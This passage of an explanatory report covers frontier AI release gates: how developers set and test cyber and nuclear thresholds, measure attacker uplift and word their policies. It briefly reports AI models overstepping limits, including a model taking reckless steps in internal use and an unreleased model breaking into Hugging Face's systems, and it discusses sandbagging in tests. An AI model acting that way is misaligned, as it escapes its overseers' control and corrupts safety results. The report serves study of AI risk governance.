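# Cybersecurity and nuclear-threat evaluations as a condition for releasing frontier AI models

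## What a release gate is and what it is meant to do

A release gate is a rule that an AI developer may not release a model, or give more users access to it, until the developer has run specified tests and put specified safeguards in place. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies apply such rules to their frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and work on a computer for long stretches without supervision. Most of these abilities are useful to ordinary people, but some would be just as useful to a criminal or a hostile state. Release gates cover a short list of the worst possible harms, including serious cyberattacks. Nuclear harm is usually covered under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

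A company writes its release gates into a frontier safety framework, a published policy that names severe risks, sets a threshold for each, and specifies what the company will do when a model reaches that threshold. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Both began as promises the companies made about their own conduct, and Anthropic still calls its policy a "voluntary framework".

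### The four steps

AI companies give much the same reasoning for release gates. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains this reasoning for cyber risks. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The developer first identifies a harm serious enough to justify holding back a model. To do this, it needs a threat model, which is a description of who might cause the harm, the steps they would take, and where an AI model could help them. Analysts often start from a past disaster, such as the 2017 NotPetya malware attack, and work backwards to find where the attackers might have got stuck.

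Next it describes the ability that would get an attacker past those points. This description is the capability threshold. The real concern is risk, but nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack with much confidence. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frameworks use ability for cyber risk because it is easier to assess than risk and a better guide to danger than computing power, though some frameworks try other measures.

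The developer then tests whether the model has the ability. One test is rarely conclusive, and the Forum recommends that firms weigh several kinds of evidence together. It also concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

The last part of a release gate is the consequence. If the model has the ability, the developer must add safeguards or wait. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, running classifiers (separate programs that screen what goes in and out), monitoring users and restricting who gets access. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, this duty begins during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. A developer can also pause releases more broadly. *Anthropic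 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace.

This scheme is appealing because people who disagree about when dangerous abilities will arrive can still agree on what to do when they do. It also rests on a view of risk that Anthropic's chief executive sets out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster. If he is right, a gate can lower the risk without forbidding the technology.

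The weakness of a release gate is that each step depends on the one before. A harm that nobody thought of gets no threshold, and a vague threshold gives testers nothing definite to look for. Someone will investigate a false alarm in testing, because it costs the developer money and draws complaints, but a false all-clear prompts no investigation.

### What the tests measure

Three different things go by the name of safety testing, and a gate needs the first two.

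A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers often run it on a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, because a model that refuses to break into a system may still know how.

A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get prohibited help from the version of the product that users will get. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats this work separately from the institute's capability testing. Over two years, its testers found ways past the safeguards of every system they tried, though some systems took far more effort than others.

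Tests of a model's own tendencies examine what it does when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether it exceeds its permissions to finish a job or misreports its work. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test, matters directly to release gates because it would make the capability results unreliable. UK AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but in work covering models up to October 2025, it had no evidence of any doing so unprompted.

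A well-behaved model can still be unsafe to release. Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) describes the model as the best-aligned the company had ever trained on essentially every available measure, meaning that its conduct best matched its developers' intentions. Anthropic still kept it from general release, largely because of its skill at attacking software. Anyone who could get around the model's restraints through persuasion, or remove them, would have been able to use that skill.

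Developers use capability results to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and safeguard results to decide whether the ones it has are good enough. OpenAI puts the two in separate documents, a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reads both before making a recommendation to the company's leadership. A very capable model can therefore pass if its safeguards are good enough. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

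### When developers run them

A model has usually been in use for some time before its public release, which is the obvious moment for a gate. Developers test saved "snapshots" of a model during training, then test again before their own staff start using it and again before customers do. For cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often test once before adding safety measures, to find the full extent of the model's cyber ability, once after adding them, and then as close to release as possible, since late training can add skills.

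The check before staff use is the newest. With earlier models, Anthropic had let employees start using a model as soon as a snapshot looked ready. With Mythos Preview it imposed a 24-hour wait for the first time, because it was concerned that the model might do damage inside the company's own systems. Staff ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, found no sign of coherent hidden goals, and opened the model to internal use on 24 February 2026. A few dozen significant incidents followed, most of them with early versions, in which the model took reckless steps to finish a task. The 24-hour check had missed the most worrying behaviour. According to Anthropic, this happened because long working sessions are hard to simulate, the worst behaviour is rare, and having only a day pushes testers towards the most blatant failures. It decided to keep the check for later models and improve it.

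Other developers have moved their checks earlier too. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on its unreleased Astra model wherever that work did not meet new security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) gives the general reason for earlier checks, which is that risks now emerge during development. A model that can break into networks has that ability in the laboratory months before release.

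### Who tests, and where the results appear

The developer's own staff run most tests, and they have the fullest access and the most obvious interest in the result. Developers also bring in outside specialists, such as security experts who probe a model by hand. Independent research organisations test models too. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Governments also have their own testers. UK AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work for the United States. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear stockpile, has classified expertise that no company can match.

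The public sees the results mainly in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. System cards have grown long, and the one for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages. It was the first that Anthropic published for a model it was not putting on general sale. A system card is the developer's own account, and developers leave some details out deliberately because a full description of a dangerous task could do harm. It can still include facts that are awkward for the developer. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, but disclosed in a footnote to the card that this decision did not stem from any requirement of the RSP, its written release gate.

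### Where the practice came from

Anthropic published the first version of the RSP on 19 September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the precautions each would require, called "AI Safety Levels". GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level. On 18 December, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which limited deployment or development according to a model's level of risk (OpenAI, 2023). The framework covered cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and autonomy. Staff scored each risk before and after safety measures (OpenAI, 2025).

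In May 2024, the practice of two companies became an industry norm, at least on paper. Sixteen developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to assess their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training; to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable; and to publish a framework explaining their assessments and thresholds. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. More companies signed later.

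The commitments were voluntary, and signatories could change their approach as long as they gave reasons in public. They have since done so. Anthropic, for example, completely rewrote its policy in February 2026 and reached the ninth version, 3.4, in July. Some of these practices have also become law. GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices align with the Californian and European rules.

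### Cyber terms

Cyber thresholds use a few technical terms that can be explained with the example of a hotel where every room has the same make of electronic lock. The lock has a flaw: under certain conditions, it accepts a key card it should reject. If neither the manufacturer nor the hotel knows about the flaw, it is a zero-day, so named because the people who could fix it have had zero days to do so. To open a door, an intruder who knows about the flaw still needs an exploit, which here would be a card prepared to take advantage of it. In computing, an exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorized access or control.

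The flaw is no longer a zero-day once the manufacturer learns of it and sends out a repair, but the card still works in every hotel that has not installed the repair. A hardened target is a hotel that installs repairs promptly and has deadbolts, cameras and a guard by the lift. There, one bad card gets the intruder only as far as the corridor. To go further, he has to use several more flaws in the right order without anyone noticing.

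Most of the difficulty with cyber gates arises because the ability to find security flaws helps both attackers and defenders. The terms used in these gates are also imprecise. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign, but that there is little agreement on how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

### Three kinds of nuclear harm

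"Nuclear risk" covers at least three things that have little in common technically.

The most serious nuclear threat is a nuclear explosive, which releases energy through a chain reaction in highly enriched uranium or plutonium and can destroy the centre of a city. These materials are scarce and heavily guarded, so lack of knowledge is only one of the obstacles to building a bomb.

The "radiological" part of CBRN is the dispersal of radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, for example by a "dirty bomb", which scatters the material with ordinary explosives. Such an attack would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion, and most of the damage would come from contamination, panic and the cost of cleaning up. But the material is much easier to get than the material for a nuclear weapon, because hospitals and factories all over the world use radioactive sources.

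Theft or sabotage at a nuclear site, such as a power station, research reactor or fuel store, is more a security problem than a physics problem. A thief could supply material for either of the other harms, while a saboteur could cause a release of radioactivity on the spot. Both would need to know about guards, procedures and control systems. Where those systems run on computers, attacking them is a cybersecurity problem. A model's score on weapons physics would give almost no information about whether it could help with such theft or sabotage.

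### Why compare cyber and nuclear

Cyberattacks are probably the easiest of the severe risks to test. Hacking happens on computers, so testers can build a safe copy of the target and let the model attack it. In a capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking exercise, the model succeeds when it recovers a hidden string of characters, which a program can check instantly. UK AISI normally repeats each task ten times per model. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine public sets of cyber tests that its members cite, and describes the list as incomplete. Outsiders can rerun many of these tests and dispute the results.

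Almost none of this applies to nuclear weapons. No company can test a model's advice by building the device, and most of the people who could judge the advice on paper work for governments under secrecy rules. US law treats nuclear weapons design information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A developer without access to classified material can ask a model textbook questions, but it cannot write the most important questions or recognise correct answers to them. It has to rely on a body such as the NNSA, which can run the tests but cannot publish the questions, the answers or, in many cases, much detail about the results.

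## What counts as meaningful help to an attacker

Almost any computer tool, such as a search engine, helps attackers a little, and so does a good textbook. AI developers therefore judge whether a model's help matters by its uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, speed or scale from using the model instead of other available means. The word also has a neutral use. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), it most commonly means any change in human performance caused by AI access, and safety researchers are mainly interested in changes that create or amplify a risk.

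Uplift is the difference between how well an attacker does with the model and how well the same attacker would do without it, so a test of the model alone cannot measure uplift.

### The choice of baseline

How much a new AI model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could use without it. Suppose a beginner has a 1% chance of breaking into a certain company with a search engine and standard hacking tools, 8% with an AI model that anyone can already download, and 10% with a new model awaiting release. AI as a whole raises the beginner's chance by nine percentage points, but releasing the new model would add two of them, because the beginner can already download the other model.

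A developer deciding whether to release a model has good reason to measure how much it adds to what is already freely available. If it adds nothing, withholding it protects nobody and deprives legitimate users. Amazon's cyber threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, requires uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

Every release raises the baseline for the next one. If four more models follow and each adds two percentage points, each increase looks small, but the beginner's chance rises to 18%. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who had run uplift studies, and one of them called this a "boiling frog" problem. Competition makes it worse, since each company can point to what its rivals have already released. The obvious remedy is to report how each model compares with both the latest alternatives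 and a fixed point in the past.

That baseline is getting harder to observe. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. All but eight had used AI tools for this work in the previous year. Comparison with a control group without AI still measures AI's overall effect, but such a group no longer reflects how most of these people work.

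### Novices, experts and models acting alone

Attackers range from hobbyists to the best-funded teams of the most capable states, and help means something different to each of them.

A novice mostly lacks knowledge. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) suggests judging whether a model makes up for that by asking whether it lifts someone into a higher tier of skill. If a technical person with no security training can use the model to work as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", that counts as uplift. This test avoids an argument over how many percentage points count, though someone still has to decide where the tiers begin and end. The paper also suggests that developers start with the least sophisticated attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

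This shortcut may not work for expert groups. They already know how to attack, so a model instead saves them time, lets them attack more targets at once, or quickly explains an unfamiliar system. A model that teaches beginners poorly could still save such a group weeks of work. Frontier safety frameworks mostly concern beginners, and the Frontier Model Forum observes that they generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may get less immediate value from a model but could do the most harm with it.

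When a model carries out an attack alone, the attacker's own skill matters little, because the person only supplies a goal and pays for the computing. An autonomous system can also work around the clock on many targets at once, so the scale of attacks is limited by money and access to the model, and no longer by the supply of trained people.

### Large gains for a few, small gains for many

The number of attackers matters as much as the gain to each. The figures in this table are invented.

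| Attackers | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Expected successes without | Expected successes with | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 skilled groups | 50% | 55% | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 novices | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Each novice is still almost certain to fail, and a trial with a hundred of them would probably produce no successes. But together, the novices account for 18 times as many extra successes as the skilled groups.

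The comparison also depends on how much harm each successful attack does. If every success costs its victim $100,000, the model adds $900,000 of expected damage through the novices and $50,000 through the skilled groups. But skilled groups tend to choose bigger targets. If each of their successes costs $10 million, the damage added through them rises to $5 million, more than the novices add. The two are equal when a skilled group's success does 18 times the harm of a novice's.

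The model may also change how many people try. If it draws in another 10,000 novices with the same 0.1% chance, the expected number of novice successes rises from 10 to 20. A test that measures only the success rate of a fixed group would miss this increase. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question whether frameworks should focus on the cumulative gain across many novices or on a gain that lets one actor attack on a large scale. Several thresholds also call for "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift without giving a number, so developers have to use their judgement.

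### Finding the step that stops most attackers

Developers rarely have good figures for all of this, so many use a shortcut called bottleneck assessment. An attack fails if any essential step fails, so testers look for the step that stops most attackers and check whether the model gets them past it.

Help with the hardest step of an attack can matter far more than help with an easy one. In a hypothetical five-step attack, a novice has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four steps and a 1% chance of completing the fifth, so the overall chance of success is about 0.66%. A model that makes one of the easy steps certain raises the overall chance to only 0.73%, while a model that raises the chance of completing the hard step to 50% raises the overall chance to about 33%.

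The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how to test whether a model helps attackers overcome a barrier. Specialists study past cases to identify the barrier, and testers choose a task that represents it. They then compare results on that task with those of people of known skill. If novices using the model do far worse than experts on the key tasks, the developer can treat this as evidence that the barrier remains. If the model overcomes every identified barrier, the developer may add safeguards or simulate a larger part of the attack.

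For cyberattacks, the Forum's candidates for meaningful help include finding a zero-day, developing complex malware and gaining further privileges in a system after the first break-in. It recommends asking whether the model does these things significantly better than other available resources. For a nuclear explosive, the most obvious bottleneck is getting the nuclear material.

The method depends on choosing the right step. The Forum acknowledges that a model may fail the chosen task and still help in a way nobody tested. An attacker can also combine two models with different strengths, and better tools developed after release may get more out of the same model.

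Another weakness is that what a model can do alone may not show how much it can help a person. In a controlled study by Yu and colleagues, an AI agent attacked a test network alone for eight hours and never gained a foothold on the internal machines. Judged on that run, the model had not removed the bottleneck. But 13 of 20 human testers using the same AI found security flaws on internal machines, compared with 3 of 20 working without AI. The testers evidently supplied something the agent lacked, although the study included only one solo run, and another might have gone further.

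### Estimating the whole chain

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on every part of the problem. The work came mainly from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. It consists of nine risk models, each for a particular kind of attacker, target and method, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four quantities:

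*expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

To calculate each attack's chance of success, the researchers split the attack into steps, estimated the chance of completing each step given success at the one before, and multiplied those chances.

They first estimated these quantities for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI, using historical incidents, published threat data and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, they used scores on two public test sets. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Estimators had to judge how each quantity would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI that could solve a given task.

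For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine security experts gave their best guesses and plausible ranges, discussed them, and revised them. A human panel for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts and had one human specialist check the answers for implausible values. They sampled repeatedly from the estimates to get a spread of possible damage for each scenario.

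With AI as capable as the best of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Projected damage was higher still for an AI that could reliably solve all the test tasks. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more, and no single one of the four quantities explained most of the increase in every scenario.

These results call for caution. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which excluded some of the costliest outcomes and lowered the average. For small-business ransomware, the human experts' estimate of the increase was sometimes more than ten times that of the simulated experts. One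 human expert, apparently overlooking the no-AI baseline, gave a figure a third its size. The largest result, for phishing, is based on two test sets that do not measure skill at deceiving people.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see precisely where they disagree, which is hard when everyone writes "moderate risk". Goemans and colleagues had earlier decided against a numerical risk threshold because it would suggest more rigour than the field had. Avoiding a numerical threshold still looks right for a release gate. A risk model whose results can change tenfold with the choice of estimators is useful for finding weak assumptions, but it cannot support a cut-off.

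### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give one group of people the model, withhold it from another, and compare the two. Few researchers have done this for cyberattacks. Meta ran an early trial in 2024 in its CyberSecEval 3 tests, on models that are now long out of date. Only two published trials since then appear to have randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. Biology has been studied more. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several human studies, including a laboratory trial with 153 novices.

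*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger cyber trial, which UK AISI commissioned from RAND, a US research institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks. Half had AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had no AI.

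AI made no statistically clear difference to whether people completed an attack. On the easiest attack, completion rates with AI were 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among more technical participants, but differences of this size could have arisen by chance. Novices' largest gains were on the first questions, which the researchers interpret as help with getting started. Most lists of bottlenecks would focus on other stages of an attack.

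Two features of the trial limit what a developer can conclude from the result. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so the trial could reveal little about how much AI helps with them. The models also had their safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much the product helps as sold, which may be much less than the model could help without safeguards.

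The trial's reassuring result was also out of date before RAND published it in May 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands and work through a task by itself, solved every one of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. It used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were publicly available models from April 2026. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

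This second study had no human participants, but it is still informative about uplift. In the trial, novices with eight hours and a chatbot had almost never solved the harder challenges. Anyone able to install Claude Code could now have it solve them, so in this case it makes little practical difference whether the AI helps a novice or acts alone. The targets were passive, though, with nobody watching for intruders. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders, who may also have help from AI.

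Yu and colleagues published the other randomised trial in November 2026. They paired 40 people by penetration-testing experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to have AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network. The testers with AI used Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely interrupted authorised work with safety refusals.

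This time the effect was large. Testers with AI found an average of 15.3 security problems, against 5.6 for those without, and the person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. But the best individual score came from someone working without it. Fifteen of the 20 testers with AI also went outside the authorised targets, compared with two of the 20 without it. That is a serious fault in a professional test, but it doesn't apply to criminals, who have no authorised targets.

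The two trials do not contradict each other. Yu and colleagues used a newer AI system that could act by itself, recruited people with relevant experience, and counted partial progress. Any of these differences could account for a larger effect. Both trials also used a control group without AI, so neither measures how much help a developer's next model would add beyond models already on the market.

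Other comparisons are weaker. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows a single novice with an AI tool and compares the results with those of 29 earlier competitors. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) covers 41 contestants who worked with AI, which shows how people use it but not how much they gained. Hack The Box, a security training company, compared 120 teams using AI with 958 human-only teams in one of its contests. The AI teams' advantage was greatest on medium-difficulty tasks, at 3.89 times, and narrowed to 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams, the opposite of the pattern the RAND trial hinted at. But contest teams are not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed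 from the rest to begin with.

Even a well-run trial has to use volunteers in place of criminals. Specialists told Paskov and colleagues that volunteers have different motives from real attackers, and that some know much more than others about using AI. They also said that a company may change a model halfway through a study without telling anyone. One specialist planning a cyber study had noticed the same model refusing more requests than before. Another pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on untested routes. A release decision also has to allow for people getting better at using the model over the following years, which no trial finished before release can measure.

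### What real attacks add

Evidence from real attacks does not have these problems of realism. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office, describes two recent cases. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack and reportedly used stolen credentials to get into several devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. In June, investigators found that an attacker had used AI agents to test malicious code against security products. Anthropic also published an account in 2025 of disrupting what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign.

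Cases like these show that attackers use AI models and for which tasks. They can also correct a threat model. For example, the February attacker looked for poorly protected devices across many victims, and a series of increasingly hard break-in tests would not measure how much AI helps with that kind of search.

They lack a control group. People were using stolen passwords long before AI models existed, and nobody knows how far the February attacker would have got without AI help. The AI may have supplied a skill the attacker lacked, or just let one person reach more victims.

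Cases are also hard to count because the record is incomplete. Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish little about their work, and what they do reveal usually concerns successful attacks. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. An AI company can spot misuse on its own service, but it can't see what someone does with a downloaded model on a private computer. A lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that a model gives no uplift, especially to skilled groups that hide well. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and threat-intelligence teams build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. This would make trends easier to see, although the database could include only attacks that someone had noticed.

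## How developers word their cyber thresholds

Before testing a model, a developer has to decide how much help to attackers is too much. Most developers write their cyberattack threshold as a sentence or two of prose, and a release can depend on how someone interprets one adjective.

### Four kinds of threshold

A compute threshold applies to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A capability threshold applies to any model that can perform a specified task, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a current web browser. A risk threshold applies to any model whose release would raise the probability of a serious attack, or the damage it would do, by more than a set amount. An outcome threshold applies to any model that would contribute enough to causing a particular disaster, such as attackers shutting down a regional power grid.

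Anyone with the training records can check whether a model crosses a compute threshold, but a small model trained heavily on security work may be a better hacker than a larger general one. A risk threshold directly addresses what people care about, but it requires the kind of estimate on which human and simulated experts sometimes differed tenfold in SaferAI's risk models. An outcome threshold also stays close to real harm, though the Frontier Model Forum says realistic and comprehensive scenarios are hard to write and test.

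Most developers chose capability thresholds as a compromise. The Forum also suggests combining methods. A developer could use computing power to select models for closer review, then compare each one with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have changed materially.

### The current wording

The Forum found that most cyber thresholds are versions of two ideas: a model that lets people with little security training carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out a whole attack by itself.

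The table below condenses six developers' wording of their cyber thresholds. The Forum recorded most of it in January 2026, and the companies may have revised it since. OpenAI restated its Critical threshold in August 2026. The Forum also lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic, but it comes from a version of the company's policy that has since been replaced. The list of thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not include cyber.

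| Developer | Level | What the model can do | Wording as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Removes obstacles that now limit the scale of cyberattacks, including by carrying out whole attacks automatically on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations | January 2026 |
| OpenAI | Critical | Finds zero-days "of all severity levels" and builds working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention; or devises and executes novel end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | August 2026 |
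| Anthropic | None | No cyber threshold | July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | January 2026 |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Automatically compromises, end to end, a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection | January 2026 |
| Meta | Cyber 2 | Automatically finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in current, popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them | January 2026 |
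| Meta | Cyber 3 | Causes widespread economic damage through long-form fraud and scams at scale | January 2026 |
| Microsoft | High | Gives attackers of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by discovering novel zero-day exploit chains | January 2026 |
| Microsoft | Critical | Gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help to identify and exploit major vulnerabilities; or enables a well-resourced expert to develop and execute novel, effective strategies against hardened targets | January 2026 |
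| Amazon | Single level | Gives a moderately skilled attacker material uplift, beyond other public research or tools, in discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | January 2026 |

Microsoft also defines Low and Medium levels. Tiers like these let a company start adding safeguards well before a model reaches the level it considers intolerable.

The boundaries between these categories are loose. The Forum classes Google DeepMind's threshold as a capability threshold, but applying it requires estimating "expected harm", so it works much like a risk threshold. The Forum classes Meta's thresholds as outcome thresholds, although testers could check Cyber 1 directly by building a simulated corporate network and letting the model attack it.

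OpenAI's wording may change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had recently said that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### What the words leave to judgement

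Terms like "significant" and "material" don't specify how much a model must help an attacker, and most thresholds that use them don't specify a baseline for comparison either. If a model cuts the time needed to write an exploit from ten days to six, one company could consider that material and another might not. Amazon's wording is the most helpful because it names a baseline and describes the attacker as someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work.

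OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical level to "hardened" ones, so much of the difference between the levels depends on the word "reasonably." Meta's examples of best-practice protection are full patching and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second check at login. Testers can build a network with both and get a clear answer about whether a model can break into it. But a network could have both without anyone watching for intruders, so a model that breaks into it might still fail against a well-run company.

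The meaning of "end-to-end" depends on where an attack starts and finishes. The start might be the choice of a victim or the first attempt to break in, and the finish might be access, theft or lasting damage. A model that performs nine of ten steps and leaves the last to a person doesn't meet the definition, even though it saves the attacker most of the work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects to the High threshold because AI might give human attackers an enormous boost before it automates anything. It also considers the Critical threshold extremely high. OpenAI's wording partly addresses the first objection, since High covers removing bottlenecks "including by" automation. The company could count a large boost of another kind, but only if it chose to read the threshold that way.

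A strict reading of "without human intervention" would exclude a run in which somebody restarted a frozen program. The researchers who had Claude Code solve RAND's simulated attacks stepped in only when a process hung, and it would be odd to say that the model needed help with hacking. OpenAI seems to read the phrase more loosely. Its *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes the Critical level as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that a person guided through two steps out of fifty would fit this description but arguably not the original wording. The looser reading is also more cautious, since more models would cross the threshold.

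It is unclear who must find something new for it to count as "novel". A zero-day is new by definition, so the word adds little to Microsoft's "novel zero-day exploit chains" (sequences of exploits used together). It matters much more in OpenAI's "novel strategies". Many real attackers get in with stolen passwords and familiar tricks. A model that used familiar methods perfectly against hardened targets could do as much harm as an inventive one and still fall outside that phrase. If any plan for a particular network counts as new because no two networks are the same, the word excludes almost nothing.

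### A model that beats ordinary software but not hardened targets

These differences matter most for a moderately capable model, such as one that can independently find unknown flaws in ordinary business software and write working exploits for them, but fails against hardened targets.

A model that automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but doesn't succeed against hardened systems, could reach Critical, the top level, at Microsoft. One route to that level is giving a low-skilled attacker meaningful help to identify and exploit major vulnerabilities, and it doesn't mention hardened targets. At OpenAI, the same model would probably reach High, because it automates finding and exploiting flaws useful in real attacks. It would not reach OpenAI's Critical level, since both routes to that level require success against hardened systems.

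The model would probably also cross Amazon's threshold if the flaws were valuable enough and no public tool could already do the same. Because the threshold compares a model with public tools, an equally capable model released by a second company a month later might not cross it.

Meta's thresholds are harder to trigger. The model doesn't meet Cyber 1, which requires breaking into a well-protected corporate network. It meets Cyber 2 only if the software counts as popular and well secured, and ordinary business software often wouldn't. This description of the model isn't enough to tell whether it meets Google DeepMind's threshold, because someone would first have to estimate the harm. Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

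If the model in the example found flaws but left people to write the exploits, it would no longer meet a literal reading of Amazon's threshold, Meta's Cyber 2 or the part of OpenAI's High level that covers vulnerabilities. A moderately skilled attacker might still be able to write those exploits.

Thresholds that count only attacks on hardened targets give little protection to organisations with weak defences, because a criminal who can break into thousands of poorly maintained systems doesn't need to defeat the best-defended ones. Microsoft's wording handles this better, though "major vulnerabilities" is broad enough that a strict reader might place many current models at its highest level.

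### Anthropic's separate treatment of cyber

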